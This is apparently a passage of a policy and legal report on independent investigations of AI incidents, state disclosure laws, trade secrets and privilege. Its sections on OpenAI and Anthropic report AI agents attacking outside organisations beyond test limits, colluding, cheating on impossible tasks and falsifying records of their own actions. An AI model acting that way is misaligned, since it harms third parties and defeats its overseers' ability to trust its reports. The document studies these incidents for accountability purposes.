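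One finding bears on safety. WilmerHale concluded that the board had not fired Altman over product safety or security, or over the pace of development. Outsiders cannot check this because the summary names no witnesses, quotes no documents and does not describe the directors' complaints. In Musk's lawsuit, the former director Shivon Zilis testified that the board had been alarmed to learn of ChatGPT's release without warning. Her testimony does not contradict WilmerHale's conclusion, since the board could have been alarmed by the release and still fired Altman for other reasons. But the summary does not show whether WilmerHale considered the episode.

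A full report may not exist. PYMNTS, relaying a Reuters story, wrote that OpenAI "has not made the report public", which suggests that one does. Farrow says that WilmerHale never put its findings in writing, and that he and his co-author confirmed the firm had given only oral briefings. His account is more specific and probably more reliable. He and many of the legal experts he consulted found this choice extraordinary because WilmerHale's investigations of the collapsed companies Enron and WorldCom had produced hundreds of published pages.

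OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for publishing only a summary. Lawyers in the data-breach interviews avoided written reports because plaintiffs might obtain them, but that does not show that OpenAI or WilmerHale had the same reason.

Oral findings are also easy to lose inside a company, because new directors have no written report to read. Altman told Farrow he believed everyone who joined the board after the review had received the briefing. A person with direct knowledge said this was untrue, and Farrow allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. If that person is right, some of OpenAI's current directors know little more about the review than the public does.

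Privilege became an issue in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI in July 2025 to give Musk documents about Altman's firing. Before the trial, Musk asked the court to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. He said that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary, and he objected to "selective privilege disclosures". He was, in effect, accusing OpenAI of using privilege as both a sword and a shield, by disclosing what helped its case and withholding the rest.

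In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California largely agreed to exclude the review. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent law firm had carried out an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied, because testing that claim would have required "a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She also saw no basis for admitting the press release. She did not decide whether any of WilmerHale's work was privileged.

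The review therefore did little to help OpenAI in front of a jury. A published report might not have done much better on its own. In the same order, Gonzalez Rogers excluded the decisions of two state attorneys general not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, partly because Musk's lawyers would have no one from those offices to cross-examine. An evaluator's report would probably meet the same objection unless its authors were willing to testify.

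### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face's systems. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate, METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had agreed from the start that they could publish the general scope and terms of their work, so readers can judge the investigation as well as its findings, but nobody has published WilmerHale's terms.

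The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the evidence, a benefit they valued at about $400,000. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers.

OpenAI originally planned one two-day visit, ending on 31 July. It invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August, after they raised questions about how it had compiled the records, and again on 15 and 16 August, after they noted that the records were incomplete. On the first two visits they worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The two sets overlapped. The investigators also had a copy of the board, with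 more than 70,000 messages and files.

The extra visits changed the results. The investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages meant a stage of a joint project. They did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the others' work. To check how complete their evidence was, they also picked 100 messages at random from the larger set and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could not have given readers this estimate if the work had ended on 31 July as planned.

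The table lists the main limits on the investigation, with the reasons that Wijk and colleagues attribute to OpenAI.

| Limit | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|
| Only events from 26 June to 13 July 2026 | A model first gained administrator access to an internal system on 26 June; the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July |
| Seven agreed questions | None reported |
| No use of the main model involved | OpenAI had closed it to its own researchers too |
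| No direct access to OpenAI's stored data, only to records it supplied on request | None reported |
| No exact times for most of the agents' actions | Recovering them would have taken too much time and computing power |
| At most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning | Intellectual property |
| No details of how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, some figures, and parts of some agents' names | Intellectual property |

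OpenAI did not cite privilege or the risk of lawsuits as a reason for any of these limits. Closing the main model looks like a security measure, although the statement that Wijk and colleagues quote describes what OpenAI did to the model without giving a reason.

The label "intellectual property" fits some of the cuts better than others. It fits details of how OpenAI trained an unreleased model, which rivals would value. The cap on excerpts is harder to explain this way because it limits their number regardless of content. The investigators' private report to OpenAI had included more than 100 excerpts. They paraphrased some of the omitted excerpts for the public, so readers lost the agents' exact words but probably not much of the substance.

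The report's most serious gap is about training. The agreed questions did not cover how the agents came to behave this way or how OpenAI could prevent it, and OpenAI redacted part of what the investigators wrote about the main model's training. The report therefore gives customers and regulators little help in judging whether the next model will do the same thing.

METR had wanted a broader investigation than the one agreed. The day before the agreement, it published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. The Decoder reports that METR wanted investigators to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledged that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts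 sooner.

Six of the seven questions resembled ones in METR's proposal, such as which models took part and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed. The investigators found that it had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way, which led agents to look for ways to cheat. This finding shifts some of the blame away from the models, but it is also useful to anyone who designs such tests.

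### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. Almost all the evidence was non-public, so the company could remove nearly everything the investigators had found. As protection, the investigators negotiated wording to tell readers where OpenAI had made cuts. They also stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

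OpenAI also commented on matters other than redactions, and the investigators made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Readers cannot see these changes. METR (2026) was more open about revising its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report, publishing both versions with an appendix on the differences. A plaintiff suing OpenAI over the attack could ask for the private report and the earlier drafts and compare the versions in court. This is a prediction based on the California rulings that made Meta produce earlier versions of its slides.

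Critics argued online that these terms prevented real independence. They objected that the team was too small, that the questions were too narrow, and that the investigators could not use the model behind about 95% of the agents. One wrote that no other industry would call such a report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite the same people again. That critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes.

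Others replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators come back for more evidence. Wijk and colleagues call the exercise an excellent precedent and stand by their conclusions. They concede part of the criticism, writing that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction.

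The critics are right about the power that OpenAI held, but they overstate how much it shortened the period the investigators could examine. Some said that the investigators could look only at 7 to 13 July, an understandable mistake because Greenblatt's (2026) own post about the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives the same dates. The full report says that the agreed period began on 26 June, but that virtually all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the difference had little practical effect. The end date mattered more, because OpenAI has said that its agents compromised more of its own systems after 13 July, and the investigators could not examine that.

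The report still has some value as independent evidence because it contains findings that a company would not choose to advertise. It found that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells to the public, took part in the attack, and that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions and successfully did so, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts. The investigators also listed every topic they had agreed not to cover, whereas OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review does not describe the limits the lawyers worked under.

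AI did much of the reading for the report, which is a weakness unrelated to OpenAI's editing. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. It left a large amount of data out of one early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. It also described an agent's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, since other copies of it had joined the attack. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. With more time, people could have checked more of the work themselves.

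### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. It later found a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic says its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of transcripts. It found that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

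Anthropic made this finding before the outside investigation had properly begun, because preparing the records led it to look again. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and the company found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe that their targets were part of a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The error in the July account favored the company, though Anthropic attributes it to wanting to disclose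 the incidents quickly.

In September Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four incidents. As written, METR's terms are much better than those it had at OpenAI. It can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees can share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

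These are promises, and there is no result yet. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they will end in late October at the earliest. When Anthropic described the agreement, it did not say whether it may redact METR's report or block its publication. This omission is important because Anthropic held a veto over METR's review of its Opus 4.6 sabotage report.

Anthropic has published the transcript of the incident it considers most worrying, saying it wanted others to be able to build on its analysis. Outsiders can now challenge Anthropic's reading of the incident by citing what the model said and did. OpenAI did not publish a comparable transcript, though it had stronger commercial reasons for caution, because most of its transcripts came from an unreleased research model, while Anthropic's came from one of its production models.

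Publishing the transcript also carried a legal risk. A company that Claude attacked could quote it in a lawsuit, along with Anthropic's description of the incidents as "serious" and its statement that testing before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour this severe. A litigation lawyer might well have advised against publishing the transcript or these statements. Anthropic published them all, but also argued that the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

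### Evaluators who arrive before an incident

METR sometimes investigates before anything has gone wrong. For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it examined AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies approved which non-public evidence the report could include.

METR's assurance that the redactions hid nothing important is valuable, but it covers only what METR had seen, not records that a company never supplied. A company that must approve each piece of evidence also has some influence over what METR chooses to request. The approvals still allowed METR's report to include a useful warning that agents working on hard tasks often broke the rules they had been given and acted deceptively. Less than two months later, agents with impossible tasks attacked Hugging Face.

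On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. According to the news agency ANI, he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedded evaluators could avoid some of the problems at OpenAI. They could watch a test while it was running instead of asking the company to reconstruct it afterwards. They would also see how a model was trained, which the Hugging Face investigators had agreed not to examine. And if the evaluators could ask for records every week, a company would find it harder to leave out a set of transcripts, whether by accident or on purpose.

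A company might also be able to share legal advice with embedded evaluators without waiving privilege, if a court treated the evaluators as the functional equivalent of employees. But they would rarely need such advice to judge a model.

The main danger is that the evaluator becomes dependent on the company. An evaluator who spends a year inside a company has more to lose from offending it than one who visits for six days, and METR has admitted that concern about future access influenced how it wrote a report. A company could reduce this pressure by giving up the right to choose when the evaluator leaves. It could also limit its redactions to trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and let someone else settle disagreements. If the company keeps the right to remove anything non-public, an embedded evaluator might learn a great deal that the public never hears.

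## Disclosure laws and their trade-secret exceptions

AI developers chose to let in the outside investigators and evaluators described so far. California, New York and Illinois have now passed laws that remove part of this choice. The largest developers must publish summaries of some safety findings and send others to the state, but they may leave trade secrets out of what they publish.

### California's SB 53

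The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A model might do this by helping someone make a biological weapon. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

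A frontier developer may redact these documents only when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law. It must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

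SB 53's list is closed, unlike the one in Anthropic's own policy, and it includes neither privilege nor fear of lawsuits. A lawyer might argue that privilege falls under compliance with the law, but privilege gives a client the right to keep legal advice private, not a duty to do so. This is an inference from the wording, not a court's holding.

The law asks only for summaries, so a developer can leave out an awkward detail without marking a redaction. The law also covers only assessments made under the developer's own framework, so an extra test that lawyers commissioned might not be covered.

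The main safeguard against selective summaries is a ban on "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company published a reassuring summary while its lawyers held an alarming result, the attorney general could argue that the summary was misleading. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that has to publish these summaries.

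SB 53 does not require anyone to check the redactions. The developer must keep the unredacted text but does not have to send it to the state. This duty matters mostly in court, where the attorney general could demand the text through discovery. A person suing for negligence could do the same, because the law leaves existing rights and remedies in place.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report some findings to the state in confidence. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company. It must also report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. The office must restrict the summaries to staff "with a specific need to know the information". Both the summaries and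 the incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists and competitors cannot obtain them by request.

The exemption covers the state's files but not the developer's, so a plaintiff could probably still demand the developer's copy in discovery. The developer also has good reason to keep legal advice out of the summaries, since most courts reject selective waiver.

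### Audits in Illinois

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows SB 53, and its rule on redactions is almost identical. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's officials have more freedom than California's to share what they receive. California's officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass an incident report to another agency, while New York's "may consider" it. New York can also share the summaries on internal use with other government bodies, and these summaries remain exempt from public-records requests. But MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law dropped the third-party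 audits required in earlier drafts.

Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 under the law, formally called the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. But the developer may require the auditor to work on site, sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on copying or taking notes. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that the auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer or receive pay that depends on its conclusions.

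Illinois therefore treats trade secrecy as a reason to control how an auditor handles documents, not to withhold them. This is the right approach, although a strict limit on notes could make the audit much worse. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack checked OpenAI's records by matching messages to transcripts, which would be very hard to do from memory.

The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's transparency rules, not whether its models are safe. Those rules include the ban on misleading statements and the limits on redaction. An auditor could therefore compare the redacted and unredacted versions of a document and decide whether each redaction was necessary, as METR did at Anthropic's invitation.

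The audit report must describe any material failure to comply and any recommendations for improvement. The developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report. If an Illinois developer's auditor finds a material failure and recommends a remedy, the developer therefore cannot keep the recommendation out of writing, as breach lawyers try to do.

State officials are entitled to see less of the audit report than the auditor. The developer sends them a redacted version and may still apply the permitted redactions if they ask for access. The act exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to have one sometimes, but the audit rules give officials no right to it. The auditor, a private firm that the developer chooses and pays, may be the only outsider who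 reads the full report unless the attorney general sues.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public receives | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Framework, summaries and a redacted audit report |
| What the state receives in confidence | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Summaries on internal use; incident reports within 72 hours |
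| Compulsory outside auditor | None | None | Yes, every year, with access to unredacted documents |
| How long the developer keeps unredacted text | Five years | Five years | Five years; the audit report for as long as the model is in use, plus five years |

None of the three laws mentions attorney-client privilege in its rules on redaction, reporting or audits. Courts seldom treat a statute as abolishing privilege when it doesn't mention it, so a developer could probably refuse to show an Illinois auditor its lawyers' advice. A dispute is more likely if the developer also withholds the results of a test that its lawyers directed. The auditor would then have good reason to disclose the withholding in its report, which must describe the information it reviewed. The developer's privilege claim might also be weaker in an Illinois court, because the state's control-group test generally doesn't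 protect what ordinary engineers tell the company's lawyers.

California has begun to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Under AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, the state must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and only registered auditors may then sell or carry out the audits the law covers. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. MLex (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly do not want AI companies to grade their own safety. A companion law, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems.

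### xAI's lawsuit over training data

A separate California law, AB 2013, has no exception for trade secrets. Since January 2026 it has required companies that offer generative AI to Californians to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. They must describe, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The law applies to models released since 2022.

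Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025, three days before the state's training data law took effect. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). xAI mainly argues that forced publication would take its property without compensation, in breach of the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution (summarised in Goodwin, 2026). It also argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow.

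The takings claim rests on *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data on its pesticides, and a 1978 amendment let the agency publish health and safety data. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing them. Monsanto could claim compensation for data it submitted from 1972 to 1978, because it was entitled to rely on federal law's promise to keep trade secrets confidential. When it submitted data later, it knew that the agency might disclose them. The Court wrote that giving up data on those terms in exchange for permission to sell a pesticide "can hardly be called a taking".

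xAI makes the claim in two forms. It argues that California is simply appropriating its secrets, and that even if it isn't, the law damages their value so badly that it amounts to a taking. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which anyone has won on the theory of outright appropriation of a trade secret. To decide whether a regulation goes too far, courts weigh the economic harm, the public purpose of the law, and whether the owner had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it invested.

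xAI's more moderate argument has a precedent in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), in which the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The tobacco companies had spent heavily on keeping their recipes secret, and the judges were not convinced that publication would do enough for public health. The decision does not bind courts in California.

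Hattingh, writing before any ruling, sets out how California can answer xAI. A high-level summary reveals little of value, because a company can disclose that it filters its data without describing a new filtering method. California can also present disclosure as a condition of selling there, which xAI is free to decline, though this argument is weaker for models already released because xAI cannot go back and withdraw them. AI companies also had little reason to expect secrecy, since California already required disclosures about products such as cookware and pesticides, and nobody had long-standing protection for summaries of training data. Hattingh concedes that the public's interest in training data is less obvious than its interest in food ingredients, and that a confidential report to a regulator might satisfy some of it.

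On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal court in Los Angeles refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continues. He accepted that xAI could sue, partly because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains. He also accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But xAI had described its secrets in such a "generalized, abstract" way that it was unlikely to win on the complaint as written, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). xAI could still succeed with better evidence.

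Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that xAI's competitors OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their summaries without suing. This suggests that a company can comply without giving away its secrets, but doesn't prove it, because xAI may use different methods and the others may have disclosed too little.

The judge was also unpersuaded by the free-speech claim. AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026) reports that he applied the *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech, which asks whether a law advances a substantial government interest without burdening speech more than necessary. He thought AB 2013 would probably pass this test.

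xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it called the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. A safe-science legal group and 28 scholars and civil society groups have supported California in Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a decision before the end of 2026. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) stresses, much of the litigation is still ahead.

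### What the lawsuit means for safety findings

A win for xAI on trade secrets would probably do little damage to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Hattingh gives two reasons: these laws let developers redact trade secrets, and they serve a stronger public interest, since they aim to prevent mass deaths and billion-dollar losses.

Safety results are also worth less to competitors than training data. A rival that learned which datasets xAI used, and in what proportions, could try to copy them. If it learned that a model can help a novice grow a virus, it would know something about the model's abilities but very little about how to build a similar model. Developers already advertise their models' scores in coding and mathematics, so they would struggle to explain why secrecy makes a worrying score on a biology test valuable.

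Even a law with no exception for trade secrets might survive a takings challenge if it required developers to disclose only dangerous capabilities. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to apply *Monsanto* to a scheme that made farmers give the government part of their raisin crop, describing *Monsanto* as a case about requiring sellers of hazardous substances to disclose the hazards. A dangerous-capability assessment fits that description much better than a list of datasets does. This is an inference, and a developer could reply that AI models are not pesticides and that it needs no government permit to sell them.

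The free-speech claim is a greater threat to safety laws, because letting developers redact trade secrets doesn't address it. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit ruled that California probably could not make online businesses write reports on the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material. The judges objected that the state was making companies give opinions about controversial speech and act as its censors. A summary of what happened when testers attacked a model is more factual, and courts give states more room to compel factual statements about products. But SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which involves opinion, so a developer challenging the law would probably start with that requirement.

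*Monsanto* also gives legislators a reason to be careful about promising secrecy. If a state lets developers treat a kind of safety finding as a trade secret for years, developers can later argue that they relied on that protection, as Monsanto did. The state could still change the rules for future models, since developers would know the new terms before doing the work. Hattingh similarly warns that today's rules will shape what AI companies can reasonably expect, and that tighter rules will become harder to pass.

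### Confidential reports in the European Union

The EU's AI Act relies less on redaction and more on regulators keeping the information they receive confidential. Companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in the EU must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies, and the Commission can demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026.

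Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. It does not let a company refuse to hand over a safety finding because it is a trade secret. Officials may ask only for what they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

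The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how companies can show that they comply. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report contains the company's assessment of serious risks, its reasons for considering the release acceptable, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The company may redact the AI Office's copy only if national security law requires it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code and xAI signed the safety chapter, but Meta refused to sign.

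The AI Office therefore receives much more than California, which gets summaries. The public may get less, because signatories promise to publish a summarised report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. People can request documents from the Commission under the EU's access-to-documents law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

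The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give injured people another way to obtain safety findings. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Most EU countries have nothing like American discovery, but under the directive a claimant who shows that their claim is plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must take trade secrets into account. It can also impose measures to keep them confidential, such as restricting who may read a document.

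If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. A developer that withheld a dangerous-capability assessment could therefore be worse off than one that produced it under confidentiality measures. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but only individuals can claim. Whether a lawyer's report is privileged will depend largely on national law and may vary between countries.

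In *Akzo Nobel*, the Court of Justice denied privilege to communications with in-house lawyers in EU competition investigations. The case concerned two emails between a manager at the chemicals company and an in-house lawyer who belonged to the Dutch bar. The Court reasoned that an employee cannot be as independent from the company as an outside lawyer. An earlier ruling, *AM&S* (1982), limits the protection to lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. Advice from an American developer's general counsel would therefore be unprotected in a competition investigation, and advice from its law firm in San Francisco might be unprotected too.

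No court or regulator appears to have applied *Akzo Nobel* to an investigation under the AI Act. The Commission could argue that the same rule should apply, since it conducts both competition and AI Act investigations. A developer could reply that the ruling concerned competition cases and that some member states protect advice from in-house lawyers. Until a court decides, a cautious developer will ask independent European lawyers for its most sensitive advice on the AI Act.

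### Employees who report a danger

A developer cannot always use trade-secret law to silence its own staff. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person is not liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer that does not notify an employee of this immunity in their confidentiality agreement cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

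The immunity does not cover telling a journalist, posting a document online or giving it to an evaluator such as METR. It also may not end a lawsuit quickly. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start, because the employee had not yet shown that he took the documents only to report a violation.

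The requirement of a suspected violation can exclude AI employees who believe that a model is dangerous but know of no law that its release would break. SB 53 protects certain employees in this situation. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or bind them by contract to stay silent, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from a catastrophic risk. They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

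SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an internal channel for anonymous employee reports. The company must update the employee who made the report every month and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom a report accuses. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. The company would normally keep its legal privilege after an employee's report, because the privilege belongs to the company and an employee usually cannot waive it without permission.

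These protections cover only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who finds an alarming test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. New York's final law has no whistleblower provisions. The bill that the Illinois Senate passed has protections much like California's and adds the state's emergency management agency to the bodies an employee may tell.

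SB 53 probably does not protect an outside evaluator's staff, because they don't work for the developer, but the federal immunity applies to any individual. If an auditor in Illinois signed a confidentiality agreement and then found evidence that a developer had lied about catastrophic risk, the developer could not use trade-secret law against the auditor for reporting this confidentially to the attorney general. The developer might still sue for breach of contract, and courts have not settled how far the federal immunity protects against that claim.

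## Statutes that protect safety information from lawsuits

California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish or report certain safety findings, but their laws do not change attorney-client privilege. A developer that wants to keep its most candid analysis out of court therefore still has a reason to put a lawyer in charge of it. A legislature could instead protect certain safety information directly, whoever wrote it, and let companies share it without losing the protection. Congress has passed such laws for hospitals, aviation, banks and companies that share information about cyberattacks.

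### The privilege that judges tried to create

Frank Bredice died in a Washington hospital in 1966 (Environmental Law Reporter, 1995). In the malpractice suit that followed, the plaintiff asked for the minutes of meetings at which the hospital's doctors had reviewed their own work. A federal judge refused the request in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970). According to *What's Good for the Goose*, a 1997 law journal note, the judge feared that doctors would stop criticising one another if a plaintiff's lawyer could quote them later, and that patient care would suffer. A plaintiff with a strong enough need could still have obtained the minutes.

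The ruling led to the self-critical analysis privilege, which covers the opinions and recommendations in an organisation's review of its own conduct but not the facts. In 1994 a federal court in Florida applied it to a company's study of pollution. The court said such a company must either investigate a hazard and create evidence against itself, or keep no record and perhaps leave the public in danger.

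Many courts have rejected the self-critical analysis privilege or kept it narrow. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), federal investigators wanted confidential peer reviews of a professor who said the university had denied her tenure because of discrimination. The Supreme Court refused to weigh the value of candid reviews against the investigators' need for evidence, because Congress had applied discrimination law to universities without protecting such files. Lower courts disagree about whether that decision rules out the self-critical analysis privilege. Some state courts also think legislators should decide whether to create it. Illinois's highest court refused to recognise the privilege in 2015, and Foley's *Different Standards for Self-Critical Analysis Privilege* (2015) lists Indiana and Rhode Island as states that had already refused to recognise it without legislation.

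Judges also doubt that companies need the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit declined to protect the minutes of a cruise line's safety committee. It thought the threat of disclosure was less likely to discourage routine safety reviews than candid analysis of a particular accident. The court did not decide whether the privilege covers reviews conducted after an accident. A federal judge in California later ordered a shipping company to produce its root-cause analysis of an accident in *Jewell v. Polar Tankers Inc. et al*.

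Courts still occasionally uphold the privilege. After a tanker and a lobster boat collided in 2015, Allison Burroughs, a federal judge in Massachusetts, let the tanker's owner withhold its analysis of the collision (*In re Block Island Fishing, Inc*, 2018). The lobster boat's owner argued that an international treaty required such reviews, so companies would conduct them even if the results had to be disclosed. Burroughs answered that a company forced to conduct a review may have no incentive to be thorough or candid. She still ordered the tanker's owner to disclose the facts it had considered and to show that it had kept the report confidential.

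Her answer would help a developer that must evaluate every model before release. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in the Ninth Circuit, and a dangerous-capability assessment done before any accident looks like the routine reviews in *Dowling*. A developer would have a somewhat better chance of protecting its analysis of an incident such as the attack on Hugging Face.

### Hospitals

Congress gave hospitals firmer protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital signs a contract with a patient safety organisation, an outside body that meets federal conditions and collects reports from several providers. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong dose, the hospital can analyse the mistake and send the analysis to the organisation, which looks for patterns across hospitals.

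The analysis is then privileged in federal and state proceedings, with a few exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime. It generally stays privileged after the hospital shares it, so the hospital can get outside help without losing legal protection. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly leaks identifiable material can face a fine.

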